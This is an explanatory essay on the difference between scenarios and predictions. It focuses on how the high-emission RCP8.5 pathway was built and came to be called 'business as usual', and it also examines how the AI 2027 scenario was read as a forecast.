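# Reading high-emission climate scenarios and AI scenario forecasts as predictions

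## Scenarios, projections and predictions

A scenario is an internally consistent description of how the future could develop under stated assumptions. A prediction, or forecast, is a statement of what will happen, or of how likely an outcome is, all things considered. People often mistake scenarios for predictions. This happened with RCP8.5, a pathway of very high greenhouse gas emissions that became widely known as "business as usual", and with AI 2027, a story with specific dates about the arrival of superhuman artificial intelligence (AI), which many readers took as a forecast for 2027.

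Climate researchers published RCP8.5 in 2011 as the highest of four Representative Concentration Pathways, a set of common inputs for climate models. The number is the pathway's radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. Radiative forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other drivers. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) puts the resulting warming at 4.9°C above the 1850–1900 level by the end of the century. RCP8.5 was published without an estimate of its likelihood. SSP5-8.5, which has similar warming, replaced it in the next generation of scenarios, and many writers use the two names interchangeably.

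*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes month by month how AI comes to automate its own development and what follows. It lists among its authors Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Eli Lifland, the top forecaster in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time ranking; and Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo called it a "scenario forecast", meaning one of many possible futures, but the one that seemed most likely to the authors.

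Readers gave RCP8.5 a probability that its developers had chosen not to assign. AI 2027 did make a claim about likelihood, but it is hard to say how strong that claim was.

### What the terms mean

The newest definition of scenarios in climate research comes from ScenarioMIP, the group that designs the common scenarios for the world's climate models. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) defines them as "plausible alternative descriptions of how the future may develop" that rest on a coherent set of assumptions. (CMIP7 is the current round of coordinated climate model runs.) The word "alternative" matters because scenarios come in sets designed for comparison, and a writer who cites only one loses that comparison.

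"Plausible" is a weaker word than "likely". Van Vuuren and colleagues use "plausible" to mean that the likelihood is not negligible, which they call a subjective judgement. They give no probabilities, but they expect people to judge the scenarios at the edges of their range less likely than those in the middle.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body that assesses published climate research. Its 2022 glossary defines scenarios in a very similar way, mentions assumptions about driving forces such as prices and the rate of technological change, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts".

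A projection is a model's result for a given scenario. For example, the temperatures that a climate model calculates from a scenario of future emissions are a projection, valid only if the scenario's assumptions hold. The IPCC's *Glossary* of 2021 defines a climate prediction as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve, starting from a particular state, over a season, a year or a decade. Such predictions are usually probabilistic because small differences in the starting state can grow large.

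Predictions and projections also fail in different ways. If a forecaster predicts a wet winter and the winter is dry, the forecast did badly. If emissions never follow a scenario, the temperatures projected for it will not occur either, but this alone is not evidence against the climate model. *What is RCP8.5?*, by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, goes further and argues that it makes no sense to call RCP8.5 right or wrong. That is slightly too generous, because a scenario can contradict itself or become implausible as the world changes, and anyone who presents it as the expected future has made a claim that can be wrong.

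A baseline scenario includes no additional climate policy, and researchers measure the effect of policy against it. Suppose a model gives emissions of 60 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year without a carbon tax and 40 billion with one. The tax then cuts emissions by 20 billion tonnes a year. This comparison is useful even if nobody expects policy to stay the same, and if a government adopts the tax, the baseline will not come true. The IPCC (2014) therefore described baselines as counterfactual constructions rather than predictions. Some baselines contain no climate policy at all, while others include policies already in place or planned, and the IPCC's 2022 glossary allows for both. The gap between the two kinds widens as governments pass more climate laws.

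The looser term "business as usual" describes the future that people expect if present trends and policies continue. According to the IPCC, researchers have used it for scenarios that assume no additional policies and a continuation of recent economic and social trends, but they now use it less often. In ordinary English, the phrase means what happens unless somebody intervenes, which is close to a prediction because readers can easily forget the condition.

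The 2026 scenarios separate these ideas. Hausfather explains that their designers dropped the baselines that assumed no climate policy. The Medium scenario holds policy as it stood in 2025 and excludes pledges not backed by policy. Van Vuuren and colleagues call it a benchmark and warn against treating it as the most likely outcome. They also say explicitly that the High scenario, which assumes that governments roll back existing policies, is not business as usual.

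### From a projection to a probability

Anyone who wants to predict warming has to know how much warming each emission pathway would bring, and also how probable each pathway is. A standard rule of probability theory combines the two. The probability of an outcome is the sum, over all scenarios, of its probability given the scenario times the probability of the scenario. With O for the outcome and S₁ to Sₙ for the scenarios:

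P(O) = P(O | S₁) × P(S₁) + P(O | S₂) × P(S₂) + … + P(O | Sₙ) × P(Sₙ)

The vertical bar means "given". A climate projection supplies only the first factor in each product, P(O | S). Hausfather's figure for the new High scenario, for instance, is 3.3°C of warming in 2100, with a 5–95% range of 2.6 to 4.4°C. That range covers only the uncertainty about how the climate would respond to the scenario's emissions, not about whether the world will emit that much, even though it looks like a forecast's margin of error.

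The following example, with invented numbers, shows how much the missing factor matters. The outcome is warming above 4°C.

| Pathway | Probability of the pathway | Chance of more than 4°C given the pathway | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | 60% | 3.0% |
| Medium | 65% | 2% | 1.3% |
| Low | 30% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 4.3% |

The overall chance is 4.3%. A reader who takes the high pathway as the prediction will report 60%, about fourteen times as much. If the reader instead sees three pathways without probabilities and weights them equally, the result will be about 21%, still about five times the overall chance.

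Dismissing the high pathway because it is improbable would be just as mistaken. It contributes 3.0 of the 4.3 percentage points, and the fact that most of the risk lies in a future that will probably not happen is a good reason to study such pathways. Van Vuuren and colleagues want their High scenario to help researchers find out what happens if climate policy largely fails, how great the risk of tipping points becomes, and how far known adaptation measures would still work. The overall chance is also sensitive to the probability of the high pathway, rising from 4.3% to 7.2% if five percentage points move from the medium pathway to the high one.

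The formula holds only if the scenarios exclude one another and together cover every possible future, and no set of a few emission pathways meets that condition. Each scenario is a single line on a chart, and the world will not follow any of them exactly. A forecaster therefore has to treat each line as a band of similar futures and then add the futures the set omits. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that the future may fall outside the range of their scenarios. The word "representative" in the RCPs' name has a related sense, since the IPCC explains that each RCP is only one of many possible scenarios that would lead to the same forcing.

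The second factor, P(S), depends on elections, fuel prices, inventions and wars, and climate physics cannot provide it. Van Vuuren and colleagues leave it for later research.

### Three kinds of scenario

Scenario writers also differ in what they mean to claim about P(S), so it helps to separate exploratory scenarios, best-guess narratives and goal-directed scenarios.

Exploratory scenarios describe what could happen under different assumptions about the uncertainties that seem to matter most, without assigning likelihoods. The High and Medium climate scenarios are exploratory. In AI, the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* contains five scenarios that differ in whether AI that automates research brings rapid growth in capability or progress levels off, and in whether one actor dominates development or several compete. Each scenario has two possible endings, and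 because the ten endings are incompatible, few readers will mistake them for forecasts.

A best-guess narrative, such as AI 2027, describes what its author thinks likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from 2026, Lifland said that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. They tried to write what they thought most likely on the most important points, then filled in many specifics that they knew to be unlikely. Even the most likely detailed story can be improbable, because each uncertain detail lowers the chance that the whole story is right. If a story contains ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

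Choosing the most likely event at every step does not solve the problem either. Lifland imagined an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. An author who always picks the most likely course will leave it out every month, even though it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years if the months are independent, so the resulting story would be too uneventful. A best-guess narrative is therefore best read as a forecast of the broad course of events, with details that only illustrate it.

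Goal-directed scenarios start from an outcome and work out how to reach it. The AI Futures Project published one, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) until 2040. The project announced it as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Alexander wrote in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it "isn't another prediction", which implies that he regarded AI 2027 as one. The Very Low climate scenario is also goal-directed. Its designers specified 1.5°C of warming at the end of the century and asked for emissions consistent with that.

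The terms used for a scenario don't reliably show which kind it is. Van Vuuren and colleagues note that some authors use "pathway" only for goal-oriented scenarios, while others use it interchangeably with "scenario". Different kinds are also presented together. The High and Very Low scenarios appear on the same chart, though High is used to explore a failure of policy and Very Low is built by working back from a target. AI 2027 has two endings, and Lifland explained that the team wrote the less likely one partly to see what success would look like.

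### Who makes and uses climate scenarios

Several professions share the work on a climate scenario, and none of them has the task of estimating P(S).

Energy-economy modellers first develop the scenarios with integrated assessment models, which simulate how energy use, land use and emissions change under assumptions about population, economic growth, technology and policy. Several teams may work out the same scenario, and the organisers choose one run, the "marker", to represent it. They adjust its figures to fit the historical record and pass them to climate modellers, who run them through models of the atmosphere, oceans, land and carbon cycle. These runs need so much computing that the set of scenarios has to stay small; the current set has seven. Impact researchers use the projected temperatures and rainfall to estimate the consequences for society and ecosystems. The IPCC assesses the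 published literature from all these fields but did not create RCP8.5, as Science Feedback pointed out when critics attributed the scenario to it.

A forecaster would have to include the damage that climate change does to farming, energy use and economic growth, but Van Vuuren and colleagues ask the energy-economy teams to leave it out. Impact researchers estimate that damage later and would otherwise count it twice, and the energy-economy models can represent only part of it. The High scenario therefore describes an economy that goes through about 3°C of warming as if the warming did no harm, and the judgement that the scenario is plausible depends on this assumption. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that their scenarios are not complete pictures of future worlds and that impact studies have to complete them.

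The process is also slow. In the previous round, it took from 2015 to 2020 to get from the first emission pathways to the last climate model runs. Several of the projected years had already passed by then, and many impact studies could only begin after that. An impact researcher who reports losses under a high scenario relies on assumptions about coal, population and policy that specialists in another field made years earlier. The methods section may cover those assumptions in a single line or leave them out.

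Fewer people worked on AI 2027 than on the high-emission climate scenarios. The same few wrote both the story and the numerical forecasts that accompany it, and they had their own views on how likely the scenario was.

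## How RCP8.5 was built and came to be called business as usual

The label "business as usual" is older than RCP8.5. The IPCC used it in its first report, in 1990, for one of four emission pathways; the other three assumed climate policies. *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021) puts that pathway's radiative forcing at 10 watts per square metre in 2100 and its warming at 2.9 to 6.2°C. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, and Justin Ritchie, an energy researcher, are prominent critics of RCP8.5, and they produced much of the evidence on how people have used it.

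The IPCC dropped the label "business as usual" from the scenarios it published in 2000. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider had wanted likelihoods attached to them, because policy analysts would otherwise have to work out their own. Other scientists involved replied that nobody could judge the likelihood of a scenario a century ahead and that trying would mislead users, and their view prevailed. The report emphasised four scenarios, so that there was no middle one for users to take as the most likely, and described a single "best guess" or business-as-usual scenario as "neither desirable nor possible". When the next set, the RCPs, came out, many users assigned their own likelihood to RCP8.5, as Schneider had worried they would.

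### Choosing the four pathways

By the mid-2000s, climate modellers needed more detailed inputs than the scenarios from 2000 offered, and researchers wanted pathways that included climate policy, which those scenarios left out. The IPCC asked for new scenarios but left the research community to develop them. Independent modelling groups built the pathways. Pielke and Ritchie write that the IPCC selected them, and an IPCC expert meeting in 2007 did discuss the choice.

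Climate modellers needed their inputs by 2010 for the IPCC report due in 2013, Hausfather (2019) explains in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, an article for the news site Carbon Brief. Until then, scenario developers had worked out stories about population, the economy and technology before passing anything to climate modellers. To save time, they now fixed the levels of radiative forcing first. Climate modellers could then start their runs at once, while other researchers worked out which social and economic developments might lead to each level. They planned to combine the two strands of work at the end.

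*The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) sets out the requirements for the selection. Published scenarios had forcings in 2100 ranging from 2.5 to between 8 and 9 watts per square metre, and some went higher. The new set had to cover that range with few pathways, because climate model runs take a lot of computing time. Neighbouring pathways had to be about 2 watts per square metre apart so that the models would give distinguishable results. The number of pathways had to be even, so that none would be the obvious middle one. Of the 324 scenarios the researchers considered, 37 from seven modelling teams met their criteria. They chose four, each from a different team.

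| Pathway | Modelling team | Greenhouse gases, in parts per million of CO₂ equivalent | Place in the literature of 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | IIASA, Austria | about 1,370 in 2100 | High baseline |
| RCP6 | NIES, Japan | about 850, stable after 2100 | Medium baseline or weak climate policy |
| RCP4.5 | Joint Global Change Research Institute, US | about 650, stable after 2100 | Intermediate climate policy |
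| RCP2.6 | PBL, Netherlands | about 490 at the peak, then falling | Strictest climate policy |

The four pathways came from different teams, which added variety but also meant that the lower ones were not RCP8.5 with climate policy added. Each team had made its own assumptions about population, growth and technology. If a researcher compares farming under RCP8.5 and RCP4.5, part of the difference comes from the number of people to feed, not from climate policy. The developers warned about this before the pathways came into use. Hausfather quotes a 2010 paper in *Nature* in which Richard Moss and colleagues ruled out using RCP8.5 as the no-policy baseline for the other three.

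Few users had reason to notice that the four pathways rested on separate assumptions about society. The public database contained emissions, concentrations and land use, but van Vuuren and colleagues left out the population and income figures because they had not designed those as a set. A climate modeller who downloaded RCP8.5 therefore did not see what population and income its emissions assumed. The names, which differ only in a number, also made the four pathways look like steps on a single scale.

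The social and economic stories appeared in 2017, about five years late. By then, the IPCC had published its 2013 report, and researchers had been using the pathways without them for years. Glen Peters, a climate researcher at the Norwegian institute CICERO, told Hausfather that only a "vanishingly small number" of modellers still understood why the pathways were developed.

### What RCP8.5 assumes

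The team at IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, took the story for RCP8.5 from a revised version of A2, one of the IPCC scenarios from 2000 (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011, *RCP 8.5*). A2 describes a divided world in which poor countries hardly catch up with rich ones, regions trade little energy or technology, and each region relies on its own fuels.

A simple identity, which van Vuuren and colleagues use to compare the pathways, shows how such a world arrives at very high emissions:

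CO₂ emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × CO₂ per unit of energy

Population in RCP8.5 passes 10 billion in 2050 and reaches 12 billion in 2100. Income per person grows slowly, to about $20,000 a year in 2100 (in 2005 dollars), which was well below the median of published scenarios. That makes a world economy of around $250 trillion, near the middle of the published range, so the high emissions do not come from an unusually large economy.

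They come largely from the third factor, the energy needed per dollar of income. Riahi and colleagues assume that it falls by 0.5% a year, half the average rate between 1940 and 2000. After a century at 0.5%, a dollar of income takes 61% of the energy it took at the start, compared with 37% at 1%. An economy of the same size therefore uses about two thirds more energy at the slower rate. In RCP8.5, total energy use almost triples by 2100.

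The fourth factor, CO₂ per unit of energy, stays roughly constant because the world keeps burning fossil fuels. Technical change is slow, and the cost of renewable energy falls by less than 10% each time capacity doubles. As conventional oil and gas become scarce, energy companies turn to coal, tar sands and oil shale. Later in the century, they also make liquid fuels from coal.

As a result, annual greenhouse gas emissions more than double by 2050 and triple by 2100, to the equivalent of about 120 billion tonnes of CO₂. Energy accounts for about three quarters of the increase, and most of the rest comes from fertiliser and more intensive farming. Cumulative CO₂ emissions over the century total about 7,300 billion tonnes.

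Published figures for the growth of coal use in RCP8.5 differ. Riahi and colleagues write that coal use rises "almost 10 fold" by 2100. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, gives a fivefold increase, and Hausfather's 2019 article gives 6.5 times the level at the time of writing. The starting year probably explains much of the gap. World coal use grew by nearly 50% in the decade before 2011, so ten times the 2000 level is less than seven times the 2010 level. Quoting one of these multiples without its starting year can therefore mislead readers.

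RCP8.5 leaves out only climate policy, so "no policy" is also too broad a description. Riahi and colleagues assume that governments carry out all their existing and planned air pollution laws and tighten them as incomes rise. In the scenario, sulphur dioxide emissions fall by about a quarter between 2000 and 2030, while CO₂ emissions rise.

In the same paper, Riahi and colleagues made a comparison that the RCPs as a set could not provide. They ran their model again with limits on greenhouse gases but kept the same population and basic story. Lowering forcing from 8.5 to 6 watts per square metre required the world to avoid about 40% of the century's CO₂ emissions. Lowering it to 4.5 watts required avoiding about 60%, and to 2.6 watts, 87%. These are estimates of what policy would have to do, starting from this particular baseline. Riahi and colleagues point out that a baseline with faster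 technical progress would have required different measures at different costs.

### High among the no-policy scenarios

According to van Vuuren and colleagues, about nine in ten of the scenarios published by then without climate policy had a lower forcing than RCP8.5. They found around 40 scenarios with a similar forcing to RCP8.5, but most no-policy scenarios ended the century with CO₂ emissions close to those of RCP6.

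RCP8.5's percentile depends on which scenarios it is compared with. Among all published scenarios, including those with climate policy, its forcing was at about the 98th percentile, as Hausfather notes. Its rank among scenarios without climate policy does not imply that a world without such policy had a 10% chance of a forcing that high, because modellers do not draw their scenarios at random from possible futures. They write some to explore extremes, some to repeat an earlier study with a new model, and some because a funder asked for them. If one team published twenty variants of a low-emission baseline, RCP8.5's percentile would rise without any change in how likely its forcing was.

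Still, in 2019 van Vuuren gave Hausfather a reason to expect medium forcing levels more often than extreme ones. A forcing of 6 to 7 watts can result from medium assumptions, from high population with low economic growth, or from the reverse. A forcing of 8.5 requires several high assumptions at once, such as rapid population growth and heavy use of coal. Similarly, two dice can add up to seven in six ways but to twelve in only one. The argument doesn't give a probability, because nobody knows how likely each assumption is or how strongly the assumptions are correlated.

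In 2011, van Vuuren and colleagues, who developed the RCPs, wrote that users should not interpret them as "forecasts or absolute bounds" and that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of them. In Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026), van Vuuren called RCP8.5 a "low-probability, high-risk scenario" and added that it "was always meant like that". The 2011 papers support the claim that its developers meant it as a high-end case, but they do not describe it as improbable or indicate how likely it was.

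### SSP5-8.5 reaches the same forcing with a different story

The stories published in 2017, called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), describe five ways population, the economy and technology could develop. Several modelling teams calculated emissions for each, with and without climate policy. In the versions without climate policy, forcing in 2100 ranged from 5 to 8.5 watts per square metre.

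Only SSP5, a story of rapid growth based on fossil fuels, could produce a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre. Hausfather quotes the developers' conclusion that this level "can only emerge under a relatively narrow range of circumstances". SSP2, the middle story, led to about 6.5 watts without climate policy. The emissions for SSP5-8.5 come from a German model called REMIND, whereas the IIASA team used its own model, MESSAGE, for RCP8.5. Annual CO₂ emissions in SSP5-8.5 are about 20% higher than in RCP8.5 at the end of the century, while emissions of other greenhouse gases are lower.

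RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 produce almost the same warming. Carbon Brief gives the IPCC's best estimates for 2081–2100 as 4.3°C and 4.4°C, respectively. But the two pathways describe nearly opposite societies. In RCP8.5, 12 billion people live on fairly low incomes. In SSP5-8.5, population peaks around 2050 and falls back to about its present level by 2100, and people become very rich.

This matters a great deal for studies of impacts, because a rich country can build sea walls and cool its hospitals, while a poor one with twice the population has more people in danger and less money to protect them. A study that takes its temperatures from one pathway and its society from the other describes a world that no one has modelled. Even specialists can easily mix the two up. In *What is a "Worst Case" Climate Scenario?*, Pielke wrote that RCP8.5 assumes a "fantastically wealthy" world, which fits SSP5-8.5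 much better. He has also criticised other researchers for mixing scenarios, reporting in *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios* (2026) that dozens of studies combine the forcing of RCP8.5 with SSP3, a story of poverty and slow growth, although the developers of the SSPs had flagged that combination as implausible.

The next round of climate model runs included two pathways from the no-policy group, SSP5-8.5 and one with a forcing of 7.0, which was near the middle of the group. Researchers who wanted to model a world without climate policy therefore no longer had to use the most extreme pathway. Yet according to Pielke, SSP5-8.5 received the highest priority in the experiments for the IPCC's next assessment because modellers wanted to compare their results with a decade of earlier work. SSP5-8.5, which had the same forcing as RCP8.5, thus took over its role and the label "business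 as usual".

### From "no climate policy" to "where we are heading"

The IIASA team used the label first. Riahi and colleagues described their pathway as "a relatively conservative business as usual case" and, in their conclusions, as "a high-emission business as usual scenario". By "a" they meant one of many scenarios without climate policy, near the top of the range. Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer about what he meant. Van Vuuren told Hausfather that RCP8.5 "was never meant to be a business-as-usual scenario". He and Riahi probably used the phrase in different senses, since their statements are otherwise hard to reconcile.

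Three claims need separating:

1. RCP8.5 assumes no climate policy.
2. Without climate policy, the world will follow RCP8.5.
3. The world is on course for RCP8.5.

The first is true by construction. The second reverses it, much as if someone concluded from "all whales are mammals" that all mammals are whales. In the notation of the previous section, P(no climate policy | RCP8.5) is 1, because the pathway assumes it, but this does not tell us P(RCP8.5 | no climate policy), which may be small. The third claim needs another factor, the chance that governments will in fact adopt no climate policy:

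P(RCP8.5) = P(RCP8.5 | no climate policy) × P(no climate policy)

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance of a world without climate policy, and a 10% chance that emissions in such a world would be as high as RCP8.5's. The chance of RCP8.5 would then be 3%. Calling the pathway "business as usual" without explanation encourages readers to treat both probabilities as close to 100%.

The make-up of the set encouraged the second claim. None of the scenarios of 2000 included climate policy, so anyone who wanted a no-policy future had to choose among several. Of the four model runs behind the RCPs, only RCP8.5's had no climate policy, so a researcher who needed a no-policy case would naturally use it. The set also happened to resemble the 1990 set, which had one business-as-usual pathway and three policy pathways, so people may have read it as they had read the earlier one.

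RCP4.5 and RCP6 could also describe a future without climate policy. Van Vuuren and colleagues explained that many baseline scenarios reached the forcing of RCP6, and that RCP4.5 was comparable to several low-emission baselines. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report later said that RCP4.5, RCP6 and RCP8.5 could all represent a world without climate policy, as low, medium and high cases, in a passage Pielke quotes in *How Could the IPCC Make an Error this Large?*. Researchers had to know the scenario literature to see that three of the four RCPs could be used this way.

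Pielke and Ritchie place much of the blame on the IPCC, which in their account labelled RCP8.5 the only business-as-usual scenario in the set and so made it look like the most likely future without new policies. They attribute the choice to continuity with earlier reports, whose highest scenarios had led to similar warming, and to the fact that strong forcing gives a clear signal in climate models. Hausfather puts more weight on poor communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. The two explanations are compatible, since an IPCC author who did not know the energy literature could easily have taken the only unmitigated scenario for the expected one.

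Emissions data then seemed to support the third claim. Global CO₂ emissions had risen by 30% in the decade before 2011, and for the first few years they roughly followed RCP8.5. Hausfather reports that some publications, prominently the US Fourth National Climate Assessment, went on to claim that the world was tracking it. But developers start all their scenarios from the same recent emissions, so the pathways stay close together for some years and, as Peters told Hausfather, all of them will look as if they are on track. They diverge mainly in later decades, so the early match is little evidence that emissions will keep following RCP8.5.

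According to Pielke (2026), the same US assessment, published in 2018, also used RCP8.5 as the reference and RCP4.5 as the result of successful policy. Under this framing, the difference between the two scenarios is the benefit of acting on climate change. Moss and colleagues had warned against using the scenarios this way eight years earlier.

Press coverage shortened the qualifications. *The Debate over the United Nations Energy Emissions Projections*, in the American Geophysical Union's news magazine Eos, says RCP8.5 is "sometimes called the business-as-usual scenario". "Sometimes" is a fair hedge, but the article also describes the RCPs as baseline scenarios created by the IPCC, when three of the four included climate policy and the IPCC had left the work to others. Experts used the label too. *Climate Scenarios and Reality*, in Issues in Science and Technology, includes a reply to Pielke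 and Ritchie from critics of their article. The critics defended the scenario developers as open about the limits of their work, and gave as an example that RCP8.5 "has long been described as a 'business-as-usual' pathway". They evidently thought the phrase disclosed what the pathway assumes, while Pielke and Ritchie thought it was the error.

### Why researchers kept choosing it

Climate modellers had a good technical reason to run RCP8.5, unrelated to its likelihood. Weather varies by chance, in models as in reality, and an effect of greenhouse gases is easier to detect when it is large compared with this noise. Pielke and Ritchie quote the developers as hoping for "a good signal-to-noise ratio".

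An invented example shows how much computing a high pathway can save. Suppose a region's average rainfall over twenty years varies by about 4% between model runs, which is the noise, and each degree of warming raises it by 2%. With 4°C of warming, rainfall rises by 8%, twice the noise, and a single run will usually show the increase. With 1.5°C, it rises by 3%, which is less than the noise. Averaging several runs reduces the noise in proportion to the square root of their number, so the modeller would need about seven runs to see the smaller change as clearly. This makes the high pathway attractive when each run occupies a supercomputer for weeks.

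This is fine as long as the result remains a projection. If an author or press officer shortens "rainfall rises by 8% under RCP8.5" to "rainfall will rise by 8%", it becomes a prediction, and calling RCP8.5 business as usual makes that change more likely. Pielke suggests that researchers also have an incentive to use high forcing, because it produces striking results that appeal to journal editors, reporters and university press offices. This is reasonable, but showing how much it mattered would require comparing accepted and rejected papers. He and Ritchie nevertheless conclude that bad faith isn't needed to explain what happened.

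Once enough papers had used the label, later authors could cite them for it. Hausfather writes that Riahi's phrase stuck "without any of the accompanying nuance". His account rests on the founding papers and on interviews with people who developed or study the scenarios. These are good evidence of what the developers intended, but weaker evidence of how the phrase spread. To establish that, someone would have to trace the phrase through citations and check which authors had consulted the 2011 papers.

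### Counting the papers

In a 2019 review for Carbon Brief, Hausfather wrote that "hundreds of different papers" had referred to RCP8.5 as business as usual. He did not make a systematic count, so the figure gives only a rough idea of how common the label became.

In the preprint *Systemic Misuse of Scenarios in Climate Research and Assessment*, Pielke and Ritchie (2020) argued that researchers had misused scenarios for more than a decade, including by treating an extreme one as the most likely future without climate policy. To measure RCP8.5's prominence, they calculated its share of all references to the four RCPs in major assessment reports. According to Pielke (2026), the share was about a third in the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report, more than half in the US assessment of 2018, and nearly 60% in the IPCC's special report on the oceans and frozen regions.

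If authors had mentioned all four pathways equally often, each would have had 25% of the references. A third is only moderately above that, while 60% is far above it. But a high pathway can have a large share even in a report that presents it carefully as a high one. If a report compares a high pathway with a low one throughout and ignores the two in between, each will have about half of the references. Warnings against calling RCP8.5 business as usual also count as references to it.

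The other counts concern the number of publications, and all of these figures come from Pielke:

| Period | Search term | Figure given | Approximate rate per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2021 | RCP8.5 | 17,000 articles | 12 |
| Early 2020 | RCP8.5 | about 20 studies a day | 20 |
| 2022 to about May 2025 | RCP8.5 | 16,900 articles | 14 |
| January 2025 to mid-May 2026 | RCP8.5 | about 7,500 articles | 15 |
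| January to mid-May 2026 | RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5 | about 30 studies a day | 30 |

The daily rates for the three longer periods are Pielke's totals divided by the number of days, and they do not fit well with the other rates. For example, 17,000 articles in four years is about 12 a day, but the figure for early 2020, in the middle of that period, is 20. The searches probably used different terms or databases. The 2026 rate also includes SSP5-8.5, so the apparent rise from 20 a day to 30 partly reflects a broader search. The safest conclusion is that in 2026 researchers were still publishing many papers a day that mention these pathways, and that the rate had not clearly fallen.

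Pielke got the two Google Scholar totals, 17,000 and 16,900, from a search in the spring of 2025. He used them to answer Hausfather, who had said that researchers' use of RCP8.5 had shifted since the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report of 2021. "Some shift", Pielke commented. His second period was only about three years and five months long, so the daily rate had risen slightly, which strengthens his point about volume. But even if the volume hasn't fallen, Hausfather could be right if researchers who once called RCP8.5 business as usual now call it a high-end case.

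A keyword search cannot distinguish between the two. It finds every paper that contains the term, whether the paper treats the pathway as the expected future, runs it as an extreme case alongside three others, mentions it once in a review of earlier work, or criticises its use, as Pielke and Ritchie do. Google Scholar also includes theses and preprints, sometimes lists the same work more than once, and only estimates totals for large searches. Spelling adds some uncertainty, since even Riahi and colleagues wrote both "RCP8.5" and "RCP 8.5". The totals also don't show whether RCP8.5's share of climate research is growing, because the number of climate papers changes too.

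To find out how authors present the pathway, researchers would have to draw a random sample of these papers for each year, read the passages that introduce it, and have at least two people classify the wording independently. Pielke's counts are consistent with almost any answer. For example, three or twenty of the 30 papers a day in 2026 could call the pathway business as usual.

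## The dispute over using RCP8.5 as a baseline

Critics of using RCP8.5 as a baseline first objected to the amount of coal it assumes the world will burn. From 2020 the dispute widened to emission trends, climate feedbacks and the purpose of scenarios. The parties often treated three questions as one: whether the world is likely to follow the pathway, whether it could, and whether the pathway is useful. The answers can differ. For example, a flood with a 1% chance in any given year is unlikely but possible, and engineers have good reason to design for it.

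### How much coal there is to burn

In RCP8.5, the world burns several times as much coal in 2100 as it did in 2010. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2016), in *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question*, examined whether miners could recover that much. (*Energy Economics* published a later version in 2017.) Their argument depends on the difference between resources and reserves. Resources are all the coal that geologists have measured or inferred in the ground. Reserves are the much smaller part that companies could, in principle, extract legally and at a profit with existing technology.

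Energy modellers had long treated coal as a backstop, a supply large enough to fill any gap left by oil and gas. They relied on the ratio of reserves to annual production, which older assessments put at more than 300 years. If reserves ran low, they expected higher prices to make more of the remaining coal worth extracting, as had happened with oil and gas.

Ritchie and Dowlatabadi found that coal prices and production had both doubled since 2000, while reserves had fallen by roughly 15% and the ratio of reserves to annual production had dropped below 100 years. The estimated energy in hard coal reserves is two thirds lower in newer assessments than in those from around 1990. Burning all the reserves listed in the late 1980s would have released more than 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon, compared with less than 400 billion for the reserves in modern assessments.

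RCP8.5's cumulative emissions of about 7,300 billion tonnes of CO₂ contain roughly 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning all of today's coal reserves would supply at most a fifth of that carbon. The rest would have to come from oil, gas, cleared land and coal not currently counted as recoverable.

Mining alone accounts for up to 80% of the decline in coal reserves since the start of the century. The 1989 total was also unusually large because assessors had reclassified China's coal in the ground as recoverable. Better surveys also lowered the estimates. When the US Geological Survey took account of land use, technology and environmental rules, it found that in some regions companies could mine less than half of the original estimate, and only 10% of it economically. Modern mining machines suit only certain seams, which helped to cut Germany's assessed reserves by 90%.

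Defenders of the high baselines compared coal use with resources instead. The baselines were plausible on that measure because they never used more coal than the Earth contains. New technology could also make more of that coal recoverable. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi considered underground gasification, which turns coal into gas inside the seam and might expand reserves by up to 300%. Engineers have known of the idea since 1868, but most trials lasted only days or weeks, many polluted groundwater, and nobody has demonstrated long-term operation in deep seams. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi wrote that if reference scenarios assumed this technology, they might as well assume nuclear fusion.

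Reserve estimates depend on prices and technology, so they cannot prove that coal will stay out of reach for a century. They are better evidence against treating a huge expansion of coal as the continuation of present trends. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi concluded only that such an expansion should not serve as a business-as-usual assumption. Revising the coal assumptions leaves the lower scenarios largely unaffected, and according to PBS's *We've Mistakenly Assumed That Coal Is Effectively Unlimited*, it does not change the forecasts for the scenario with the lowest emissions.

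### The case for about 3°C

In a January 2020 comment in *Nature*, "Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading", Hausfather and Peters argued that even if the coal is there, people may not want to burn it. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a climate service at the University of Victoria in Canada, summarised the comment and the exchange that followed.

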